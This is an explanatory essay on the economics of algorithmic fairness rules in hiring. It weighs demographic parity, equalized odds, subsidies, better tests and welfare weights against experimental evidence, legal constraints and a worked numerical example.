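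One group's history of higher training costs was enough to make employers discriminate against it even after costs became equal. The subsidies eliminated or reversed the hiring gap, but much of it returned after the short subsidies ended. Even the larger of these, which made it profitable to hire every purple worker, had little lasting effect.

Dianat and colleagues attribute this to firms' beliefs, which changed more slowly than their hiring. They asked firms how likely each worker was to have trained. Based on the answers, firms would have hired purple workers without a subsidy only 42% of the time during the short, small subsidy and 47% during the large one, compared with 67% during the long one.

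The results have other explanations too. During the short, small subsidy, only 65% of purple workers trained, just below the two-thirds that firms needed to break even without a subsidy, so firms were right to hire fewer of them afterward. Participants also saw average training rates over all earlier rounds, including the first ten, when training made no sense for purple workers. By the end of this subsidy, the displayed average for purple workers was about 41%. In Coate and Loury's account, employers look only at the latest cohort, so they would learn faster.

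The long subsidy left a smaller gap than the short ones, but the gap in the long-subsidy sessions was also smaller to begin with. Field evidence on temporary policies is more encouraging. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Conrad Miller found that some benefits of temporary affirmative action lasted. Miller attributes this to improvements in employers' hiring practices.

The subsidies also had little effect on total welfare, measured as workers' and firms' combined payoffs excluding the subsidy. The paper doesn't report this total, but one can estimate it from the payoffs and average rates by assuming that workers' and firms' choices were independent. The total per worker-firm pair fell by about 1% during the short, small subsidy, barely changed during the large one and rose by about 2% during the long one. Pairs with purple workers produced more, while pairs with green workers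 produced less because fewer green workers trained and got jobs.

It is unclear whether the subsidies caused the decline among green workers, whose payoffs had not changed. Every session included a subsidy, so there is no comparison group. Firms continued to hire fewer green workers after the subsidies ended, which suggests that at least part of the decline had another cause.

In Coate and Loury's model, training is worth nothing to someone who is sure of getting the job, which is why hiring people who fail the test discourages training. In this experiment, a worker who was certain to be hired still earned 200 tokens more by training. Real jobs may be more like the experiment than the model if skilled workers keep their jobs longer or earn promotions. Demographic parity would then discourage training less than it does in the running example.

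No experiment appears to have directly compared demographic parity with equalized odds. Feltovich and colleagues impose equal hiring rates, and Dianat and colleagues pay subsidies. The prediction that equalized odds equalizes effort therefore has not been tested directly in an experiment.

### Evidence from supermarkets and schools

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied effort after hiring. They followed new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts, which in effect assigned them to managers almost at random. They measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which records how quickly people link North African names with words for incompetence. They then compared how minority and majority cashiers' performance changed between more and less biased managers.

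Under biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and were less likely to stay late. They earned about 2.5% less as a result. On average, minority cashiers served about as many customers as majority cashiers, but on days with unbiased managers, they served 9% more. The main reason seems to be that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers. Surveys gave little sign that the managers were openly hostile to them.

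The study by Glover and colleagues casts doubt on the hiring models' assumption that two quantities are fixed, though it doesn't show whether people train less before they apply. One of these quantities is the employer's gain from a skilled worker. If biased managers reduce the output of minority workers, a profit-maximizing employer sets a higher hiring cutoff for them even when it judges their skills correctly. Glover and colleagues think this may explain why minority cashiers outperformed their coworkers when working under unbiased managers.

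The second is the value of the job to the worker, which depends on how much better it is than the alternative. If a job pays 10% more than the next best one, a 2.5% pay cut removes more than a quarter of that advantage and of the incentive to train. Workers who expected such a cut only in the better job would therefore train less, even if equalized odds gave both groups the same chance of being hired for it.

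Experiments in schools come closer to measuring effort before selection. *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment* (2014) reports a field experiment in grades 5 to 8 that reserved some prizes for disadvantaged pupils, to imitate preferences in university admission. It found no evidence that this weakened incentives for the advantaged pupils. *Affirmative action and effort choice* reports an experiment in high schools in disadvantaged areas of Queensland, Australia. Pupils competed at a simple task, and the top third received a higher rate of pay. Giving the lowest third a head start increased effort.

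University admission resembles hiring because people prepare before they know the outcome, and a preference changes how well they have to do. But university places are limited, as were the best rewards in these experiments, so the results fit the contest models better than Coate and Loury's model, in which jobs are unlimited. In a contest, a head start can motivate people who would otherwise have no chance, and it can make their rivals work harder to stay ahead. Grades and tests also show admission officers much of what a student has learned, whereas an employer may see only a noisy sign of skill. Participants in the experiments also worked for a prize for only a few hours, a much smaller commitment than years of training.

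### When applicants can improve the score without the skill

Most of the models above let applicants improve their expected score only by becoming skilled. In practice, applicants can also rewrite a résumé, rehearse answers or cheat. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models both genuine improvement and this kind of gaming. In the model, gaming raises the score without changing skill. Genuine improvement makes the applicant skilled and usually raises the score by more, but takes more effort. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Goergen and colleagues, which found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an algorithm to assess them.

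A made-up example shows how a lower cutoff can then discourage training. Suppose that gaming adds 10 points to a score and training adds 30, that gaming is easier, and that the job is worth the effort of either. With a cutoff of 60, unskilled applicants who score between 50 and 60 game the score, those between 30 and 50 train, and those below 30 do neither. If the cutoff falls to 50, applicants between 40 and 50 switch from training to gaming, while those between 20 and 30 begin to train. Total training falls if more of the group's unskilled applicants score between 40 and 50 than between 20 and 30.

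Fairness rules that lower the cutoff for a disadvantaged group can weaken its members' incentive to improve their skills. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that demographic parity and equal opportunity can do this when the employer ignores how applicants will respond, even if both groups can game and improve equally easily. An employer that anticipates the response sets stricter cutoffs, and can satisfy the same rules while preserving or strengthening the incentive to improve. Their numerical results use partly synthetic data based on American credit scores, so they do not establish how often real applicants choose gaming over training.

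Gaming also makes the score noisier. Artificial intelligence (AI) could do this on a large scale by helping unskilled applicants produce the kind of letter or work sample that used to suggest skill. Suppose that, in the running example, AI raises the share of unskilled applicants who get unclear results from 20% to 24% in both groups. Only one in 20 of the applicants who used to fail would now get an unclear result.

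Even without a fairness rule, this eliminates the higher equilibrium. If employers accepted applicants with unclear results, the incentive to train would be 0.7 × 0.76, or 0.532, so 53.2% would train. But employers would now need about 54.5% to be skilled to break even on those hires, so they accept only applicants who pass. A's skill rate falls from 56% to 49%, the same as B's, and total welfare falls from 0.712 to 0.463 per applicant, before subtracting what people spend on gaming.

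The skill gap disappears, and the market satisfies both fairness rules even if neither is imposed. Neither rule restores the lost effort, because the problem is no longer a difference between groups. Employers could recover the loss with a test that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work sample, if it costs less than the welfare it restores.

### When applicants do not know the rule

People can respond to a cutoff only if they have some idea of what it is. In the running example, B's skill rate rises to 56% if its members think the chance that employers will accept their unclear results is above one seventh, the same tipping point as for partial compliance by employers. Moderate uncertainty can therefore end a self-fulfilling gap without any rule. But equalized odds might have little effect on B's training at first if B's members don't believe that employers will follow it.

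*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what applicants should be told about a fairness rule. The researchers argue that announcing the rule can widen the gap between groups, because the advantaged group may be better at adjusting its applications to it. In their model, if the rule is secret, decision-makers accept fewer qualified people and both groups spend more on adjustments that don't fit the rule. They propose publishing a list of possible rules without revealing which one applies, so that applicants learn the actual rule from repeated decisions. In simulations, this produced smaller gaps and more acceptances of qualified people than full disclosure or secrecy.

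This solution suits someone who can revise and resubmit an application better than it suits someone choosing a degree, because the feedback comes after the training decision. Lv and colleagues define social welfare as the number of qualified people accepted. This measure leaves out employers' losses on unskilled hires and the cost of training, so their results do not show which policy gives the highest total welfare.

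Knowing which group a policy favors may also matter. *Who's who* (Trieu, 2025) compared quotas for one known group with quotas that could favor either of two groups. A quota only for women did not lead more women to enter a competition, but a quota that covered both women and a group defined by an assigned color increased entry among those it favored.

Ignorance of the rule can even prevent the patronizing equilibrium, which requires members of B to know that employers are hiring people who fail the test. Suppose everyone in B expects employers to accept unclear results, but only some know that a failing applicant may also be hired. The others have the full incentive to invest, 0.56. If fewer than about 79% of B know, B's skill rate under demographic parity rises to 56% instead of falling to 44%. Employers can then meet the rule without hiring anyone who fails, as the uninformed applicants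 expected.

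## What could a regulator impose, and are there cheaper ways to narrow the gap?

### What a regulator has to know

A regulator can check demographic parity by counting applicants and hires in each group, but checking equalized odds also requires knowing how many rejected applicants were skilled, which employers rarely learn.

In the running example with no rule, employers hire 34.3 of every 100 applicants from B, and all of them are skilled. B's TPR depends on how many of the other 65.7 were skilled, and could be anywhere from 34.3% if all were to 100% if none were. The true figure is 70%, but nobody can work that out from hiring and performance records. For A, the same records are consistent with any TPR from 61% to 100%. Because the two ranges overlap, a regulator could not prove a violation of equal opportunity. It could prove a violation of equalized odds, since the FPR is zero in B and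 at least 20% in A, but it could not measure the size of the violation.

Employers could fill this gap in their records by hiring some rejected applicants at random. But only 22% of those rejected from B are skilled, so each such hire would lose the employer 0.94 on average, almost as much as a skilled hire earns it. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) points out that even for people who are hired, an employer's only records may be performance reviews, which may be biased.

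A regulator can estimate the TPR more cheaply from the employer's own predictions about everyone who applied. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) studies rules based on such predictions for employers that use machine learning, because a regulator can demand to see an algorithm's predictions but not a manager's private opinions. In its version of Coate and Loury's model, a rule is ideal if it helps the disadvantaged group in every unfair equilibrium and allows only fair equilibria to remain. Equal opportunity is ideal if the predictions are correct and skill affects the evidence in the same way in both groups, but demographic parity is not, because of the patronizing equilibrium.

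Equal opportunity can fail if the predictions are biased. Suppose employers in the running example wrongly believe that 30% of B is skilled, when the true rate is 49%. They estimate that an applicant from B with an unclear result has a 39% chance of being skilled, instead of 59%. Fewer of the people they reject appear to be skilled, so B's estimated TPR rises from 70% to 78%. This makes the employers' strict cutoff look fairer than it is, although nobody in B has a better chance of getting the job. Zhu proves that biased beliefs can hide the gap completely, so that an unfair equilibrium survives under the rule. The estimate can also be wrong if an employer trained its model on a different mix of applicants from the one it now faces.

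Zhu proposes a rule called common identity, which avoids both problems. The employer predicts each applicant's chance of being skilled twice, once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and averages the two using fixed weights. It must then apply one cutoff to the averages. In the example, an applicant from A with an unclear result has a 66% chance of being skilled, and one from B has a 59% chance. With equal weights, both applicants get about 62%, so the employer has to accept both or neither.

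This rule treats applicants with the same record alike, but the employer has to keep group membership in its data. Zhu shows why with an example in which an employer hires people who have good grades and a reference letter that calls them "wonderful". In one market the letters describe real ability. In another, the writer uses "wonderful" as a code for the favored group. Without data on group membership, the two markets can look identical, so no rule can permit the letters in one and forbid them in the other. With that data, a regulator would see that in the second market the letters predict nothing within either group.

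Rambachan and colleagues also favor disclosure over restricting the data employers can use. In their model, if employers have to reveal their data, training procedure and decision rule, a regulator can let them use any characteristic that predicts performance and still eliminate discrimination. But the result concerns employers who dislike a group whose members are as productive as others with the same characteristics, and does not cover a group whose members train less because employers expect them to.

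### What the law allows

The Civil Rights Act (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)) forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies to both the strict cutoff for B in the no-rule market and a lower cutoff meant to achieve parity. It is less clear whether a score that a model computes from a résumé counts as a test.

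An employer that obeys this ban uses one cutoff for everyone, which satisfies equalized odds only if the test works equally well for both groups. In the earlier example, where the test is noisier for B, employers with one cutoff accept everyone with a pass or an unclear result, which gives the same outcome as equal opportunity. To satisfy equalized odds, they would have to reject some applicants who passed because those applicants belong to A, and the ban appears to forbid that. So American employers probably could not adopt equalized odds for race or sex where it would do the most damage.

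Banning the use of group membership does not always improve welfare, though. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) describe their employment model, in which removing this information can help both employers and applicants, hurt both, or help one side at the other's expense. The result depends partly on which equilibrium the market is in.

American law also restricts disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group disproportionately. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. Under 1978 federal guidelines, a group's hiring rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority. The order could not repeal the statute, so rejected applicants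 can still sue employers themselves.

The four-fifths guideline does not permit separate cutoffs. An employer whose hiring rates are too far apart has to change its test, justify it or change the cutoff for everyone. In the running example, B's hiring rate without a rule is 53% of A's. If employers accepted unclear results from everyone, B's rate would be 91% of A's in the first cohort and equal to A's later.

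The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Abrahamsson* (2000) that an employer may not automatically prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better qualified one. That makes a lower cutoff for one sex hard to defend. The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Providers of this software must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and under strict conditions they may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct them. The act does not require demographic parity or equalized odds. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

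### Rules that only limit the gap

Suppose the law did let employers use separate cutoffs, and required only that B's hiring rate be at least four-fifths of A's. In the running example, employers would have to hire 51.8% of B, which they could do by hiring 70% of B applicants with unclear results and none who fail. B's incentive to train would rise to 0.54, so 54% of the next cohort would train. Employers would then voluntarily hire all B applicants with unclear results, and the share of B who train would reach 56%. Strict parity instead leads to the patronizing equilibrium, where 44% of B train.

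The table gives total welfare per applicant in three versions of the example: the original, one where training costs B 20% more, and one where the test is much noisier for B.

| | Original | Training costs B more | Test noisier for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| Strict demographic parity | 0.713 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| Four-fifths of A's hiring rate | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.700 |
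| One cutoff for everyone | 0.725 | 0.717 | 0.702 |
| Equalized odds | 0.725 | 0.717 | 0.151 |

The four-fifths rule never does better than one cutoff for everyone, but in every column it does better than having no rule. A regulator can enforce it by counting hires. It does not close the skill gap in the last two columns, where B reaches only 46% and 33%. The results depend on B being 5% of applicants. If B were larger, employers might comply by hiring fewer people from A.

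A regulator could instead limit the gap in effort directly. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) study a decision-maker that scores people on several features, such as education, which people can improve at a cost. The model works as follows:

1. An outside party, such as a regulator, decides which features people should be encouraged to improve, and how to measure the difference between the groups' efforts to improve them.
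2. The decision-maker chooses the largest difference it will tolerate.
3. It picks the scoring rule that best serves its own goal, such as accurate prediction, within that limit.
4. People see how others in their group scored, estimate the rule from this, and decide what to improve.

Efthymiou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the decision-maker's loss for each allowed difference in effort between groups, so it can estimate the worst case before adopting a limit. They also computed the actual trade-off on a standard dataset about American adults, split by age, country or education. Limiting the difference in effort hurt the decision-maker most when the groups differed in the features that the outside party wanted people to improve. For example, if education predicts performance well but is harder for one group to obtain, the decision-maker may have to put less weight on education to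 even out the incentives, which makes its predictions less accurate.

Some regulators may want only to keep the disadvantaged group from having weaker incentives, and would not mind if it had stronger ones. A limit that does only this is harder to compute, and Efthymiou and colleagues solve a stricter version instead. Setting any of their limits requires knowing how difficult it is for each group to improve, which is harder to find out than a hiring rate. They also measure loss by the decision-maker's own objective, which does not show what happens to total welfare.

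### Paying workers or employers

Coate and Loury compare two payments that a regulator could make using only the information it needs to enforce parity. One goes to each worker from B who gets the job, and the other goes to the employer. The payments have different effects because equal-pay law keeps wages for the job equal across the two groups. In an ordinary market, wages would adjust, so it would not matter who received the money.

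A payment to workers makes the job worth more and so strengthens B's incentive to train at any given cutoff:

incentive of B = (job value + payment) × (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, a payment just above 0.014, or 2% of the job's value, is enough to get more than half of B to train under the strict cutoff. Employers then begin to accept unclear results, and B's skill rate briefly exceeds A's. The regulator can then phase out the payment, and B's rate settles at 56%. A payment that is too small narrows the gap only while it lasts. If the job were worth 0.64, the payment would have to be more than 0.074, or about 12% of the job's value.

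If training costs B 20% more, the regulator has to pay more than 0.157 at first, then slightly over 0.05 indefinitely to keep B's skill rate above 50%, the level at which employers accept unclear results voluntarily.

A subsidy to employers lowers B's cutoff. In the example, employers lose 0.024 on an average applicant from B with an unclear result, so a subsidy just above that amount would end the self-fulfilling gap. A subsidy as large as 1.5 per hire would backfire, because it would cover the whole loss on an unskilled worker and leave employers no reason to reject people who fail. In the example, demographic parity creates an implicit subsidy of this size, more than 60 times what is needed.

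Coate and Loury show that when the score is finely graded, an employer subsidy of any size may fail to close the gap. If group A's cutoff is already below the one that best motivates training, an employer that thinks both groups are equally skilled will set an even lower cutoff for group B when it is subsidized to hire from B. Members of B then have less incentive to train than members of A, so they cannot be as skilled while the subsidy lasts.

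Neither payment helps if employers hire nobody from B and nobody in B trains. Workers will not train for a bonus they don't expect to receive. Employers will ignore a subsidy that is smaller than their loss on an unskilled hire. If the subsidy is larger than that loss, they will hire everyone, so workers will still have no reason to train.

The best-known American subsidy of this kind is the Work Opportunity Tax Credit. In the standard case, it is worth about 40% of the first $6,000 of a new worker's wages, up to $2,400. It covers groups such as veterans, people with felony convictions and certain welfare recipients, and does not depend on race or sex. A 2020 law authorized it for people who started work by the end of 2025.

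*Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* (Huang 2026) reports that studies consistently find the credit barely changes employers' hiring standards. One possible reason is that employers find it too much trouble to claim. Huang proposes another explanation, in which a firm offers a menu of contracts to workers who privately know how hard they find the work. Workers in the covered group can prove their membership, and others cannot fake it.

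If the work tends to be harder for workers covered by the credit, the firm offers them separate contracts and accepts less suitable workers from that group, taking more of them as the credit rises. If the work tends to be easier for them, perhaps because an agency has already screened them, the firm offers many of them the same contracts as everyone else. Researchers would then see little change in hiring standards even if the firm responded perfectly to the credit.

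Huang also finds that the credit cannot hurt covered workers through the contracts they are offered, because they can always take a contract meant for other workers. This finding differs from Coate and Loury's warning mainly because Huang's workers do not choose whether to train. A credit that leaves hiring standards unchanged also gives people no new reason to train. When subsidies do change hiring, the effect may fade after they end, as it largely did in Dianat and colleagues' experiment.

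### Paying for skills and better tests

A regulator could also reduce the cost of training. The favorable result in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* applies to subsidies that make people better at the job, such as tuition for a good school. Subsidizing test preparation may raise scores without raising skill, and other research finds such subsidies can hurt the disadvantaged group.

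Coate and Loury point out that subsidizing training in both groups would raise efficiency, because people deciding whether to train ignore the benefit to others. This benefit is large in the running example, where each additional person who trains raises employers' profit by 1.3 once employers accept unclear results. Wages are fixed, so the worker receives none of it.

A grant of 0.1 to everyone who trains would raise the skill rate of both groups to 66% and total welfare from 0.712 to 0.850 per applicant. No fairness rule in the table above raises welfare by more than 0.013. The grants would cost taxpayers 0.066 per applicant. Even if each dollar of tax revenue cost the economy another 30 cents, total welfare would still be 0.830.

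As before, effort is hard to verify. A government can observe whether someone paid tuition or completed a course, but not how hard they studied, and some people who paid or finished would learn little.

If B's problem is a noisy test, a better test may be the most direct remedy. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that statistical discrimination may weaken or disappear when decision-makers have better information, and that other policies against it are less well understood. In the example with the noisier test, giving B the same test as A, without any fairness rule, would raise B's skill rate from 28% to 49% and total welfare from 0.696 to 0.712. Then using one cutoff for everyone would raise the skill rate to 56% and total welfare to 0.725. Nobody in A would lose, and the regulator could pay for the test if employers would not.

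Employers sometimes know little about a group because they have hired few of its members. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), firms that learn from past hires may underrate a minority by chance and then never hire enough of its members to correct the mistake. Temporary affirmative action improves both welfare and equality in that model.

### How much weight should the worse-off group get?

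So far, a dollar has counted the same no matter who receives it. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues for judging decisions by their effect on people's welfare, with more weight on those who are worse off. Kasy objects that most definitions of fairness treat only departures from profit maximization as unfair. By that standard, the no-rule market in the running example is fair, because employers judge B correctly and maximize their profit.

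Rambachan and colleagues build such weights into a hiring decision with a limited number of places. If output from members of B counts 1.2 times as much as output from members of A, an applicant from B with a predicted output of 50 ranks equally with one from A with a predicted output of 60. The greater weight lowers B's cutoff but gives the employer no reason to make the predictions less accurate. However, the employer in their model takes applicants' skills as given. When applicants can respond, a lower cutoff may reduce B's skill rate, so a regulator should apply the weights to the equilibrium reached after they respond.

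If gains to workers in B count ω times as much as anyone else's, a rule is worth adopting when

ω × (gain to B's workers) + (change for everyone else) > 0

The table applies this to four cases from earlier sections in which a rule lowers unweighted total welfare. "Everyone else" means employers and workers in A.

| Amounts per 100 applicants | Gain to B's workers | Change for everyone else | Weight needed |
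|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, stakes for employers doubled | 1.2 | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| Parity, training costs B 20% more | 1.5 | −2.7 | 1.8 |
| Equalized odds, test slightly noisier for B (22% unclear) | 0.9 | −2.2 | 2.4 |
| Equalized odds, test much noisier for B | 0 | −54.5 | None |

A weight of two is not extreme if workers in B are much poorer than the owners of the firms that employ them, so a regulator could reasonably support parity in the first two cases. But a policy that gives B as much while others lose less would be better.

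In the last case, no weight on B's workers is large enough, because they gain nothing. The same is true when parity lowers A to B's level and leaves B unchanged.

A supporter of such a rule has to argue that inequality is bad in itself. Patty and Penn offer one way to make that idea precise. They call a decision rule envy-free if nobody, before being assessed, would rather belong to the other group. When people's preferences don't depend on their group and the decision is yes or no, an envy-free rule must have equal error rates. In the example with the much noisier test, equalized odds is envy-free. Under equal opportunity, an unskilled person in A would rather be in B, where the chance of getting the job is 50% instead of 20%.

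Someone who holds this view can weigh the welfare lost against the gap closed. In that example, equalized odds closes a skill gap of 28 points and lowers total welfare by 0.545 per applicant, or about 0.02 for each point. That is a large loss given that a better test combined with one cutoff closes the same gap and, unless the test is very expensive, raises total welfare.
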